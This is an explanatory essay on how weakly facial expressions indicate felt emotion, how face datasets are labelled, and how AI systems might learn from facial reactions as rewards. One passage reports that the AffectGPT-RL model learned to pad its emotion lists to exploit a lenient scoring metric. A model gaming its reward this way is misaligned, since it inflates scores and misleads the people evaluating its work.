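A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology, where a single cause rarely explains much of what people do, but small for someone who has to judge one face. If strength of expression and strength of feeling both follow a bell curve, the person with the stronger expression will also have the stronger feeling in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. *Faking It Isn't Making It* cites both camps and reports general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but that the link is weak and variable.

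### Six hundred photographs of actors

Experiments that ask people to pose emotions usually describe the situation in very little detail. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* gives the example of telling participants that a cousin has just died and asking what expression they would make. Barrett argues that such prompts invite stereotypes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, 2021) therefore used 604 photographs that Howard Schatz had taken of actors playing detailed scenes. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley.

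The team first had 839 people rate the written scenes, without the photographs, for 13 emotions. This gave each scene an emotion label that owed nothing to the actor's face. Three trained coders then recorded the action units by hand, because they had found that software systematically miscoded some of them. Finally, the team compared each pose with the textbook expression for its scene's emotion:

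match score = 2 × shared action units ÷ (units in the pose + units in the textbook expression)

If the textbook expression for anger has units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor shows 4, 7 and 25, they share two units and the score is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. A perfect match scores 1.

The median score was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe reached 0.63, but on only two scenes. The other nine emotions, including anger and sadness, scored below 0.4. Le Mau and colleagues say that actors scowled about 30% of the time when portraying anger, and that half of all scowls came in scenes of other emotions.

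They call the second figure specificity, but it is the share of scowls that went with anger, which depends on how many angry scenes the books contained. There were 128, or 21% of the total. Actors scowled in 30% of these, or about 38. About as many scowls came from the other 476 scenes, so actors scowled in roughly 8% of the scenes that weren't about anger. A scowl was therefore nearly four times as common in anger as elsewhere. This is a rough estimate from posed photographs, but most studies of spontaneous expression leave this number out.

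### From a scowl to a probability

A widely quoted figure is that people scowl in about 35% of angry episodes. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* attributes it to meta-analyses and explains that it includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. The estimate is fairly generous, since it is also at the top of the 11% to 35% range in the 2019 review, and Le Mau and colleagues put the figure at approximately 30%.

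Assume also that people scowl in 10% of moments when they aren't angry, and that they are angry in 5% of all moments. Out of 2,000 moments:

- 100 are angry, and 35 of those include a scowl.
- 1,900 are not angry, and 190 of those include a scowl.
- That makes 225 scowls, of which 35 are angry, or about 16%.

The detector could recognise every scowl perfectly and still be wrong about anger five times out of six. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

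odds of anger after the scowl = odds of anger before × (0.35 ÷ 0.10)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 3.5, which measures the strength of the evidence. The odds of anger before the scowl are 5 to 95. Multiplying them by 3.5 gives 17.5 to 95, which is again a probability of 16%. The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability of anger only from 5% to 3.7%.

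The same calculation works for a smile and enjoyment, although the inputs here are guesses. Suppose people smile in 40% of the moments they enjoy and in 20% of other moments, because they also smile to greet, thank and reassure each other. The likelihood ratio is then 2. If students enjoy 30% of their moments with the tutor, a smile raises the probability of enjoyment from 30% to 46%.

| How common the emotion is | Probability of anger after a scowl | Probability of enjoyment after a smile |
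|---|---|---|
| 1% of moments | 3% | 2% |
| 5% | 16% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 18% |
| 20% | 47% | 33% |
| 30% | 60% | 46% |
| 50% | 78% | 67% |

A scowl from a customer at a complaints desk is therefore much better evidence of anger than the same scowl from a student at home. If a company tests its detector on equal numbers of angry and calm faces, the bottom row applies to its test, but the second row may apply where its customers use the detector.

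The result is just as sensitive to the assumption that people scowl 10% of the time when they are not angry. If anger has a base rate of 5%, lowering that assumption to 5% means a scowl indicates anger 27% of the time, while raising it to 20% reduces the figure to 8%.

### Triumph, concentration and politeness

*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) opens with a close-up of a woman who appears to be screaming in terror, her brows furrowed, eyes squeezed tight and mouth wide open. The full photograph shows Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

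Cropping the picture removes the context a viewer needs to judge how common each emotion is in that situation. Suppose this face is ten times as likely in terror as in triumph. If triumph is a hundred times as common as terror at the end of a won tennis match, triumph is still the better guess by ten to one. Anyone who can see the racket makes this correction without effort. The photograph shows that a very intense expression can still be ambiguous, but it can't show how often such mistakes happen, because Barrett chose it for being misleading.

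Concentration is a more common problem for a tutor. Barrett reports that people who see a scowling face may take it for sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone. Even researchers who believe in distinct expressions expect some overlap. Keltner and others, in a list reproduced in the 2019 review, include the lowered brow (unit 4) in the expressions for anger, confusion, fear, pain and sadness. Suppose a student concentrates for 40% of a lesson and lowers the brow in a fifth of those moments. The same student is angry for 2% of the lesson and scowls in 35% of those moments. The camera will then record about eleven scowls of concentration for every angry one. A designer who penalised explanations for making students scowl would therefore mostly penalise the ones that made them concentrate.

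Smiles have the same problem. The raised lip corner (unit 12) appears in six of the 18 expressions on that list, including interest and embarrassment. Requiring raised cheeks as well, the mark of a Duchenne smile, wouldn't reliably filter out polite smiles, because people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy. Such smiles often signal friendliness or submission. Some people also smile when they are frustrated. A student who thanks the tutor with a warm smile may have found the explanation useless.

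### Why the link might be stronger than it looks

One reason to distrust the low figures is that real emotion is hard to produce in a laboratory. Suppose angry people scowl 60% of the time and calm people 10%. If a film meant to anger everyone angers only half the audience, researchers will record scowls from 35% of viewers. Studies that ask participants what they felt avoid much of this error, but not all of it, because people report their feelings imperfectly. The judo winners are harder to explain this way, because their victories were real. And a fractions lesson probably provokes feelings as mild as those in a laboratory.

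Mild feelings may not show on the face. If so, the link should be clearer in intense episodes. The correlation of 0.30 between felt and shown intensity gives this some support. Le Mau and colleagues tested the idea on the 444 scenes that raters found most intense. The average match score was 0.30, close to the 0.32 for all scenes, but the share of expressions that appeared with the wrong emotion rose from 58% to 77%. Intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once, which may be why. This evidence comes from actors, so it doesn't rule out a stronger link in spontaneous reactions.

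Amusement may be a better candidate than happiness because it is narrower and often has an obvious trigger, whereas happiness covers everything from contentment to the joy of winning a medal. Researchers who favour a larger set of emotions, like Cowen's, add that a poor result for six textbook faces is weak evidence about what the whole face can convey. Their strongest evidence is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which linked facial movement to 12 dimensions of reported experience. But predicting experience from facial movements across thousands of reactions, as that study did, is easier than reading one person's feeling from one face.

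Context clearly helps, although much of the improvement may come from the context alone. Le Mau and colleagues found that when people rated the actors' faces alongside the scenes, their ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. These ratings measure onlookers' judgments, not anyone's feelings. Still, if a tutoring system already has a record of the student failing the same problem four times, the webcam may add little information.

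A photograph also leaves out timing. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue that the face is always moving and that genuine expression involves muscles throughout the body. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* describes a study that coded actors' faces frame by frame and recorded how long each movement lasted. A tutor could use this information, since a brow that drops when a problem appears and relaxes when the student solves it probably indicates effort. But timing helps only if it raises the likelihood ratio for spontaneous expressions, and recording more frames doesn't automatically do that, because thirty frames of one scowl are nearly a single piece of evidence.

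### What a weak link can support

The second premise holds only in a weak form, so its usefulness depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 16%, the tutor has good enough reason to ask whether the explanation made sense, since asking takes little time and the student's answer is better evidence than the scowl. But the scowl alone is a poor reason to record the explanation as a failure.

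Averages over many students can be more informative, but scowl rates differ less than anger rates do. With the figures from the Bayes example, the share of moments with a scowl is 10% plus a quarter of the share of moments with anger. If version A of the tutor angers students in 5% of moments and version B in 10%, scowls will appear in 11.25% and 12.5% of moments. Version B causes twice as much anger, yet the scowl rates differ by only 1.25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the designer would need about 10,500 independent moments from each version, which a popular product could collect.

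More data would not help if the two versions also differed in how often students scowl for reasons other than anger. Suppose version A sets more interesting problems, and students concentrate harder, so they scowl in 12% of their calm moments instead of 10%. Version A's total scowl rate then rises to 13.2%, which is higher than the other version's even though version A makes students angry half as often.

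## What face datasets label and what detectors learn

The calculations so far assumed software that recognises every scowl, but real detectors have to learn to recognise scowls from examples. A developer collects thousands of face pictures, attaches a label such as "happiness" to each, and adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The network therefore learns to predict whatever the labels record, which may be the expression a photographer asked for or a stranger's impression of the face.

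The fractions tutor needs labels that record the student's emotion (the third premise) and a detector that works as well on the student at the webcam as on the pictures it was trained on (the fourth premise).

### Faces made on request

The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) dataset is one of the oldest collections still in use. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) describes how Lyons and two colleagues made it in 1996. They gave ten Japanese women a word for each of six emotions, plus one for an expressionless face, and asked for three or four poses of each. The women watched their reflections and triggered the shutter themselves. The public version has 213 of these photographs. Sixty other Japanese women then rated how strongly each face expressed each of the six emotions.

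Each picture has two descriptions, the word given to the poser and the observers' average ratings. The highest-rated emotion matched the requested one in 81% of the pictures, including every happy pose but only 25% of the fear poses, which observers more often took for surprise or disgust.

Neither description records what the women felt. Lyons insists on this in reply to Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, whose 2019 essay presented JAFFE as data for teaching machines to recognise emotions. He says the team wanted to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception, needed only the observers' ratings for that, and never claimed that the women felt what they posed. Other researchers nevertheless began to train software on the pictures. Lyons (2020) recalls in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that the first was Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher who had heard him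 give a talk. Lyons doubts that many engineers who later used JAFFE thought much about the psychology of emotion.

Zhang concluded that his network had outperformed people because it matched the requested poses more often than the observers did. Lyons objected that the comparison was unfair because the network had been trained on the requested poses, while nobody had told the observers what the posers were trying to do. The test also didn't separate women whose faces were in the training data from new ones, and in a later study accuracy on new people was significantly lower.

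The Cohn-Kanade dataset also consists mostly of posed faces. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database* explains that an experimenter described and demonstrated each facial movement before the participant made it. *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) expanded the collection to 593 short image sequences from 123 adults. Trained coders recorded the action units at the peak of each expression, and a second coder checked about 15% of them. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.82, where 1 means coders always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict. This is good agreement about facial movements, but it doesn't measure agreement about emotions.

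The emotion labels were less satisfactory because they recorded the expression the experimenter had requested, regardless of what the participant did. Lucey and colleagues replaced them with labels based on the action units. They labeled a sequence "happy" only if it contained unit 12, which raises the lip corners, and "angry" only if it contained units 23 and 24, which tighten and press the lips. They also watched each sequence to check that it looked like the emotion. Only 327 of the 593 sequences qualified for an emotion label.

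These labels are cleaner, but they depend on the second premise. Everyone labeled happy in CK+ smiles because the team required a smile for that label. The dataset therefore can't show how often happy people smile, and a detector trained on it has no examples of happy people who aren't smiling.

CK+ also contains 122 unrequested smiles that participants gave the experimenter between tasks. Groups of 10 to 17 viewers judged whether each smile was amused, polite, embarrassed, nervous or something else. The team accepted a label if at least half the viewers chose it and no more than a quarter chose any one alternative. Viewers often disagreed, and only 54 smiles met that standard, of which 23 were labelled polite and 19 amused.

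### Faces from the web

Posed collections are small, so developers turned to search engines. Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville created FER-2013 for a machine learning contest described in *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013). They collected the pictures through Google image searches for 184 emotion-related keywords. Human labelers then rejected pictures whose labels looked wrong. The remaining 35,887 face images are greyscale and only 48 pixels across, and their labels derive from the search keywords.

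People don't match these labels especially well. In small tests for the contest, Ian Goodfellow found that human accuracy was about 65%, give or take 5 points. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) reports 58% for annotators who labeled a sample of 500 faces. Software does better, and the network in *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) reached 73%.

The network predicts FER-2013 labels better than the human annotators do, but this doesn't show that it detects feelings people miss. Lyons's objection to Zhang applies here as well. The network was trained on thousands of FER-2013 labels and could learn which faces tend to turn up in a search for "angry" and survive the screening, while the annotators had no such training.

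*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) compares the emotion words used to search for pictures with the emotions annotators saw in them. The team ran 1,250 emotion-related queries in six languages. Annotators labeled 2.7% of the pictures returned by searches for disgust as disgusted and 33% as happy. For fear, they labeled 4% as afraid and 29% as happy. The team thinks this is because people prefer to publish pictures of themselves looking happy.

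AffectNet's labels are human judgments. Twelve trained annotators at the University of Denver labeled 450,000 images, nearly always with one person per image. To measure agreement, two annotators independently labeled 36,000 of them and chose the same category for 60.7%. They agreed on about 80% of happy faces but only 51% of neutral ones.

Those 36,000 images became the test set, so the team had to settle the disagreements. If one annotator had chosen the emotion in the original search query, the team used that label. This settled 29.5% of the disagreements, and the team picked one of the two labels at random for the rest. By this arithmetic, about 28% of the test set, or some 10,000 images, has a randomly chosen label, and no detector can learn to predict which of the two was picked.

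OpenFace 3.0 scored 60% on AffectNet, which is close to the rate at which two trained annotators agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the annotators could also choose options such as "uncertain" and "no face", which the toolkit couldn't. But it suggests that a much higher score might come as much from matching the habits of the 12 people in Denver who labeled the images as from reading faces better.

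AffectNet's annotators used the category "none" for faces that showed a state outside the dataset's eight emotion labels, such as boredom, tiredness, confusion, shame or concentration. When one annotator chose "none", the other did so less than 10% of the time. A detector trained on the eight labels has no label for any of these states.

Annotators agreed more on how pleasant a face looked. Two annotators' ratings of pleasantness (valence) correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.57 for arousal. A designer who wants to know whether a student's face would look pleasant or unpleasant to onlookers therefore has a fairly stable target, although it still only measures the onlookers' impression.

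Using more raters makes that impression more stable. For the RAF-DB dataset, described in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, Li, Deng and Du (2017) collected about 40 labels for each of some 30,000 web faces and used a statistical procedure to filter out unreliable labels. Procedures of this kind alternate between estimating the best label for each picture and estimating how far to trust each rater. With no independent record of what the person felt, they can measure a rater's reliability only by agreement with other raters. If most people mistake a polite smile for joy, collecting 40 labels will make the mistaken label look more certain.

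### Spontaneous faces, and the few people anyone asked

Other researchers film people reacting to something and label only their facial movements. Mavadati and colleagues filmed 27 adults watching short video clips for DISFA, released in 2013, and a coder scored the strength of 12 action units in every frame. For BP4D (2014), Zhang and colleagues filmed 41 young adults in eight situations, including a sudden noise, an insult and a hand in ice water. These labels record that a brow went down, not whether the person was angry or concentrating.

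AM-FED, which Mollahosseini and colleagues describe, comes closest to the tutor's conditions, with 242 webcam videos of people watching Super Bowl commercials in uncontrolled lighting. An early detector tested on it had an area under the curve of 0.90 for smiles but only 0.70 for lowered brows. This figure is the probability that the detector scores a frame with the movement higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. If a modern detector had the same imbalance, the tutor would detect a student's amusement more reliably than a frown.

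Few of these collections record what anyone felt. Mollahosseini and colleagues mention three earlier datasets in which participants reported their feelings: Belfast with 60 people, DEAP with 32 and RECOLA with 46. Together they cover 138 people, compared with AffectNet's 450,000 images. The 45,231 self-rated reactions described earlier, from viewers of evocative videos, are a much larger exception. Self-reports are scarce because researchers can't ask strangers in web photographs what they felt, and filming and questioning people costs far more than downloading pictures.

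### Faces that belong to nobody

For *EmoNet-Face*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) used AI image generation to make more than 200,000 pictures of faces. Their prompts covered 40 emotions and bodily states and varied the age, gender and ethnicity of the person described. One prompt asked for a 70-year-old Hispanic or Latino woman with a strong expression of triumph. The woman in the picture does not exist, so the label cannot match a felt emotion, and the picture shows what an image generator produces in response to the word "triumph".

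The team recruited 13 annotators with psychology degrees. Four of them rated each of the 2,500 pictures in the test set from 0 to 7 on all 40 categories. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha averaged 0.19 across emotions. It reached 0.58 for elation, 0.56 for amusement and 0.46 for anger, but was slightly below zero for interest, concentration and contemplation.

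Schuhmann and colleagues call 0.19 moderate agreement and attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless annotators. They may be right about the cause, but "moderate" is generous for a figure so close to chance. Either way, the practical difficulty remains that four experts who looked at the same face couldn't agree on whether it showed interest.

In a second set of 19,999 pictures, annotators only said whether a given emotion was present. Alpha was even lower, at 0.09, although raw agreement in each round of checking was between 75% and 94%. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each said "no" to 95% of pictures at random, they would agree on more than 90% of them.

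The following table summarises the datasets that label faces with emotion words. The agreement figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Dataset | Size | What the emotion label records | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 213 photographs | The word the poser received, with observers' ratings alongside | Top rating matched the request for 81% of poses |
| CK+ | 327 labeled sequences | A pose that contains the prescribed action units | Kappa of 0.82, for action units only |
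| FER-2013 | 35,887 web images | A search word, after human screening | People matched the label 58% to 65% of the time |
| AffectNet | 450,000 web images | Usually one annotator's impression | Two annotators agreed on 60.7% |
| RAF-DB | About 30,000 web images | The filtered opinion of many onlookers | About 40 labels per image |
| EmoNet-Face test set | 2,500 generated images | Four experts' ratings of a face that belongs to nobody | Average alpha of 0.19 |

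### What 90% accuracy can mean

Developers usually report how often a detector matches the labels in its test set. A designer who cares about feelings also needs to know how often those labels match what people felt. Suppose a detector chooses among six emotions, its labels match the felt emotion 60% of the time, and the detector matches the labels 90% of the time. Assume also that label errors and detector errors are independent and spread evenly over the other five emotions.

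- The label is right and the detector matches it for 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of faces.
- The label is wrong and the detector disagrees with it for 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% of faces. One in five of these disagreements happens to land on the felt emotion, which adds 0.8%.

The detector therefore agrees with the felt emotion on 54.8% of faces. A company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for software that is wrong about people's feelings nearly half the time. Even if the software reached 100% accuracy, its agreement with the felt emotion would rise only to 60%.

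The labels match the felt emotion on 60% of faces, and the detector differs from the labels on only 10%. Even without the independence assumption, the detector must therefore match the felt emotion on between 50% and 70% of faces.

Label errors don't always limit a detector in this way. If annotators make random mistakes, a network trained on enough faces can average them out and become more accurate than its labels. But a program that always identified people's feelings correctly would match these labels only 60% of the time, far below the detector that scored 90%. To score that high, the detector must have learned to reproduce many of the annotators' mistakes. That is possible only if the mistakes follow a pattern, as they would if annotators regularly mistook polite smiles for happiness.

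### Acted and natural frustration

In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (2011), Mohammed Hoque and Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab tested what happens when posed faces are used in place of real feelings. To produce the acted clips, they first asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience and a delightful one to a cartoon figure on a screen, and encouraged them to show the emotion in their face and voice.

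For the natural clips, they frustrated 27 graduate students with a web form:

1. The form asked for the date and time without saying which format it wanted, then rejected the answer.
2. It demanded at least 500 characters of biography, and the experimenters had disabled copying and pasting.
3. It showed a running timer and the false claim that 94.5% of previous participants had finished in under two minutes.
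4. It ended with a series of nearly unreadable CAPTCHAs and rejected whatever the student typed.
5. It then asked the student to look at the camera and explain why they had been so slow.

The students next watched a video of a laughing baby and told the camera a funny story from their own lives. Afterwards they reported how frustrated and how delighted they had been. The researchers dropped the frustration clips of three students who had guessed the purpose of the form.

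In a study by Hoque and Picard, about 90% of the people who acted frustration did not smile, while about 90% of the students who were really frustrated did. Hoque and Picard suggest that the students were being polite or smiling to cope, although each of them was alone in the room. The study is small and its participants came from one university, so the 90% shouldn't be taken as a general rate. But it shows that acted data can be badly misleading, since a detector trained on the acted clips could learn to treat a smile as evidence against frustration.

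The researchers then trained five kinds of classifier to distinguish frustration, delight and neutral clips from features of the face and voice. The best one was right for 88% of the acted clips and 48% of the natural ones. Always choosing the most common category would have been right for about 38% of the natural clips. The researchers trained separate classifiers on the natural clips, so the drop isn't simply the result of training on the wrong data. Natural expressions were harder to tell apart, at least for software that averaged each clip into a single set of numbers.

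People also had trouble telling frustrated smiles from delighted ones. When 12 people looked at eight still pictures of smiling students, four showing frustration and four showing delight, none did better than guessing. Annotators like these would have given the pictures useless labels.

Smiles of delight often built up gradually, while smiles during frustration tended to appear as sudden spikes. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) followed up this difference in timing in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Did you know most people smile when they are frustrated?*, their software distinguished the two kinds of smile better than people did. This is encouraging for the fractions tutor. The researchers knew each student's situation and had asked how the student felt, so the software could learn something onlookers didn't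 know, which it could not have learned from labels based on their guesses.

### From the dataset to the webcam

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on which images its developers use to test it. Among the leading systems that Mollahosseini and colleagues listed in 2017, one scored 93% on the posed faces of CK+, another 71% on FER-2013, and a third 56% on AFEW, a set of film clips. The systems and tasks differed, so the decline is only a rough guide to how much harder uncontrolled pictures are.

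*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight products on the same 937 videos, some posed and some spontaneous. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, and human observers did better. The two best products came close to the human observers on posed expressions, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones. Developers have since replaced much of this software, so the figures are out of date, but they show that a good result on posed faces was a poor guide to performance on spontaneous ones.

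Mollahosseini and colleagues ran Microsoft's commercial emotion service on AffectNet. It was right on 94% of neutral faces and 85% of happy ones, but on only 25% of fearful faces, 27% of disgusted ones and 4% of contemptuous ones. Its overall accuracy was still 68% because the test set contained so many happy and neutral faces. When the team gave every category equal weight, accuracy fell to 48%. A simple network trained on AffectNet scored 63% on the balanced measure. Part of its advantage probably came from learning how AffectNet's annotators used the labels.

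Li and colleagues found that the action units accompanying each basic emotion were much more diverse in RAF-DB, which contains faces from outside the laboratory, than in laboratory data. CK+ requires unit 12 for happiness, so a detector trained on it would be poorly prepared for that variety. Synthetic faces may not solve the problem, and Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well models trained on them work on real people.

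### Whose faces, and whose judgments

The fractions tutor would mostly watch children, but face datasets contain mostly adults. The participants in CK+ were between 18 and 50, and the prompts for EmoNet-Face described people from 20 to 80. In a sample of AffectNet faces, software estimated that about 11% belonged to children under 10 and 3.9% to people aged 10 to 19.

Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021) tested four commercial systems in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* and found that all four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults. They found little or no difference in accuracy between men and women, even though some well-known datasets contain more women than men. JAFFE contains only women, and 69% of the adults originally filmed for CK+ were female.

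Emotion detectors can score similar expressions differently depending on the person's race. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran two commercial services on photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue accounted for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. Although nobody had recorded what the players felt, the results still show a problem, because equally broad smiles shouldn't produce different anger scores. This kind of error could also skew a comparison of two AI systems if the racial makeup of their users differs.

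Culture affects the labels as well as the faces. In a later study with JAFFE pictures, 82% of Japanese participants classified one anger pose as anger, but only 34% of Americans did. For one disgust pose, the figures were 66% and 18%. Lyons chose these pictures to illustrate the difference, so they don't show its typical size. But a company that hired Americans to label them would get different labels from one that hired Japanese annotators, and each company's detector would look accurate when tested against its own annotators' labels.

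Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) pooled earlier studies for *Facial Expression Production in Autism* and found that autistic people made facial expressions less often and for shorter periods than other participants, but not less intensely. If the tutor counted smiles per minute, it could score an explanation as disliked when an autistic student had enjoyed it. Measuring each student against their own average, as Jaques and colleagues did with their viewers, would remove some of this error. It wouldn't help if the student smiled in different situations from other people, or hardly at all.

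### Multimodal models and open vocabularies

Newer systems avoid some of the older limits. A multimodal language model can describe the emotion in a picture in free text, so its developers don't have to choose seven or eight emotions in advance. It can also use speech and surroundings.

In 2025, Schuhmann and colleagues asked several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and versions of Gemini, to rate the EmoNet-Face pictures. On average, the models' ratings were not reliably closer to the experts' than random ratings were. Gemini models reached moderate agreement in some settings, and results varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. Some models refused the task or returned answers that the team's software couldn't read. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current ones can do.

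The team's own model, EmpathicInsight-Face, did much better. It learned first from labels that Gemini 2.5 Flash generated for about 200,000 pictures, then from the experts' yes-or-no judgments. Its agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other, which the team calls human-expert-level performance. But the experts agreed little with each other, averaging only 0.20 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Schuhmann and colleagues also say that matching the experts' agreement doesn't necessarily amount to emotional understanding.

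In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open-vocabulary recogniser to list the emotions of a person in a short video. They scored each list by comparing it with one from human annotators, using emotion wheels (diagrams that group related words) so that "joyful" could count as a match for "happy". They then used this score as a reward in training. The best versions scored about 68 out of 100 on a test of 532 clips.

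During training, the model learned to produce long lists of emotion words, because the scoring rule did not penalize synonyms and each extra word was another chance to match one of the annotators' words. The team added a length penalty that shortened the lists, but the metric hardly distinguished concise lists from padded ones, with a score of 68.4 without a penalty and 68.1 with the mildest one.

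These systems often have more than a face as input. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the same project, gives the example of a clip in which a man stutters and asks why everyone is looking at him. The expected answer is that he is surprised, nervous and dissatisfied. His eyes are wide open, but someone who couldn't see him could infer much of that answer from his words and stutter. This extra information is useful to a tutor, but it means that a higher score on such clips isn't necessarily evidence of better face reading.

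Both projects' scores measure agreement with annotators. Open vocabularies let annotators describe a face more precisely, and larger models can predict those descriptions more accurately, but the developer still does not learn what the person felt. A model that gets better at matching annotators could also get better at reading feelings, since annotators are often right. To check, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with people's own reports of what they felt.

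### When an onlooker's judgment is the right target

Onlooker labels are still what a developer needs for some purposes. Schuhmann and colleagues want animated characters to have expressions that users can understand, so the viewer's impression is the right thing to measure. Someone rehearsing a speech may want to know whether they look nervous, regardless of how they feel. Lyons's original use of JAFFE was also sound, because he wanted to model how people see faces and asked people what they saw.

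Teachers adjust their explanations according to how students look, but they also know their students, have seen their recent mistakes and can ask them questions. Annotators who label a cropped photograph have none of those advantages. A defender of emotion detection can reasonably point out that teachers can't see into students' minds either, but this only partly supports the claim that software would be good enough if it matched a good teacher's impression of a face.

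Accurate names for detector outputs would prevent much of the confusion. The output of a detector trained on AffectNet could be called "most raters would call this face happy", and its accuracy would then be how often that was true. The name should also include who the raters were, because Japanese and American participants classified the same JAFFE poses differently. Schuhmann and colleagues propose that software should estimate a spread of plausible emotions instead of a single answer. An estimate that 50% of raters would see amusement and 40% politeness would be less convenient as a reward than a single label, but it would preserve the disagreement among raters.

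If the designer of the fractions tutor wants to know what students feel, the most useful data would come from those students. The tutor could occasionally ask how an explanation felt, and the designer could compare the answers with the detector's output. If the detector agreed with 60% of 200 independent answers, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a detector that agrees with students 90% of the time.

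## Experiments that trained AI systems on people's faces

The fifth premise is that the face is reacting to the AI's work, and that people react more positively to the work the designer wants. Asking students how they feel can show whether a detector reads them correctly, but a correct reading doesn't help the tutor if the student is smiling at a text message. Researchers have tested this premise with a drawing program, a simulated gripper and several simple games. The results are better than one would expect from the weak link between faces and feelings, partly because the experimenters removed most of the other things a face could have been reacting to.

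### The attribution problem

Suppose the student frowns four seconds into the tutor's second explanation. The frown might be about the sentence the student has just heard, the whole previous explanation, a quiz the student expects next, or a noisy sibling. The attribution problem is working out which event, if any, a reaction is about.

Facial reactions are hard to match to events partly because their timing varies. Cui and colleagues marked when frowns, nods, smiles and other gestures began while people watched their simulated taxi. Frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event they went with, but reactions in general were likely to start anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. The early reactions make sense because a viewer can see the taxi heading for a parked car. A tutor that speaks 150 words a minute says 16 words in that 6.4-second span,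 so you couldn't tell from a single frown which phrase was confusing.

If designers know roughly how long people take to react, they can spread the credit over recent actions. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone proposed in 2009 for training agents with button presses, does this with a simple rule:

credit for the action k steps ago = probability that a person takes k steps to react

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an observer who reacted immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. If that observer approves at step 10, a program given these delays assigns a credit of 0.3 to step 10, 0.6 to step 9 and 0.1 to step 8. The paper found that feedback could harm agents that treated it as immediate. An agent that steps towards the exit of a maze and then away from it may receive approval for the first step just as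 it takes the second, and so learn to turn back. The paper's own method coped even though it wrongly assumed that the three delays were equally likely.

Spreading credit across actions doesn't help when a student reacts to a sibling's noise. The rule treats every reaction as a response to something the agent did, so it will attribute this one to whatever the tutor was explaining at the time.

Some designers have turned facial expressions into rewards by fixing their meaning in advance, so that a happy face counts as +1 and a sad one as −1. Others have trained a reaction mapping to learn the meaning from examples.

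### Deciding in advance that a smile is good

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment by Joost Broekens, who gave each facial expression a fixed value and added it to a robot's ordinary reward. The robot learned significantly faster than one without this feedback. The software needed nine stickers on the person's face to read their expressions. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues also used a fixed formula in their robot language tutor, combining each child's valence and engagement into one reward. They ran it with 34 preschool children over two months, far longer than most experiments of this kind.

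Arakawa and colleagues combined feedback from a person with a reward from the task itself. Their agent learns two estimates for every action a in a situation s. Q(s, a) is the task reward it expects in the long run, and H(s, a) is the person's reaction. It then picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks towards zero during training, so the person's reactions guide the agent's early exploration, but the task reward determines what it does in the end. This is a good safeguard against misread faces, since a misread smile can send the agent down the wrong corridor early on without changing what finally counts as success. It only works if the designer has another reward besides the person's reactions. For the fractions tutor, that reward could be scores on a fractions test.

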